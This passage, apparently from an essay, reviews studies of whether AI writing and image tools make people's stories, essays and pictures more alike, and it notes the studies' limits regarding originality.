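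A made-up example shows that those results are compatible. Suppose 100 writers each pick one of 1,000 possible plots at random. They will use about 95 different plots. If they all take suggestions from a model that favours 50 plots, they will use only about 43. Each of the 50 might be fresher than what the writer would have thought of alone, so each writer is right to accept the help, even though readers of the whole collection get less variety.

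Writers who use ChatGPT may not notice their ideas becoming more like other people's. Barrett Anderson and colleagues had 36 people come up with ideas using either ChatGPT or Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice for artists. Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT, but each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool. In another experiment, people had to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan, and nine of those using ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

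Whether AI help makes people's writing more alike also depends on the model. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained further on human feedback. They reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much the points overlapped in wording and meaning. InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, but GPT-3 did not. The extra similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Training a model to give answers that people approve of may therefore be part of the cause.

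The best evidence on pictures comes from an art-sharing website, where Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee studied more than four million works by over 50,000 users, some of whom had started using image generators. They used software to describe what each picture showed, then measured how much each description differed from those of earlier pictures. After users adopted AI, their subjects became less novel on average, but their most novel pictures became more novel. These users chose to adopt AI, so something else about them may explain part of the change.

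Sheffield Hallam University's *In the AI of the Beholder* describes an artist's series of generated UFO pictures that illustrates the sameness of AI images. Nearly all of the pictures show the same smooth metal disc and beam of light, familiar from twentieth-century films.

All these experiments used models that are now several generations old. In most of them, participants also used the same model for much the same task, which encourages similar answers, whereas in ordinary use people ask for different things. The results are still a good reason to expect typical stories and pictures to become more alike. They are weaker evidence about originality in Kant's sense, which depends on exceptional work, because average originality can fall while the best work becomes more unusual, as apparently happened on the art website.
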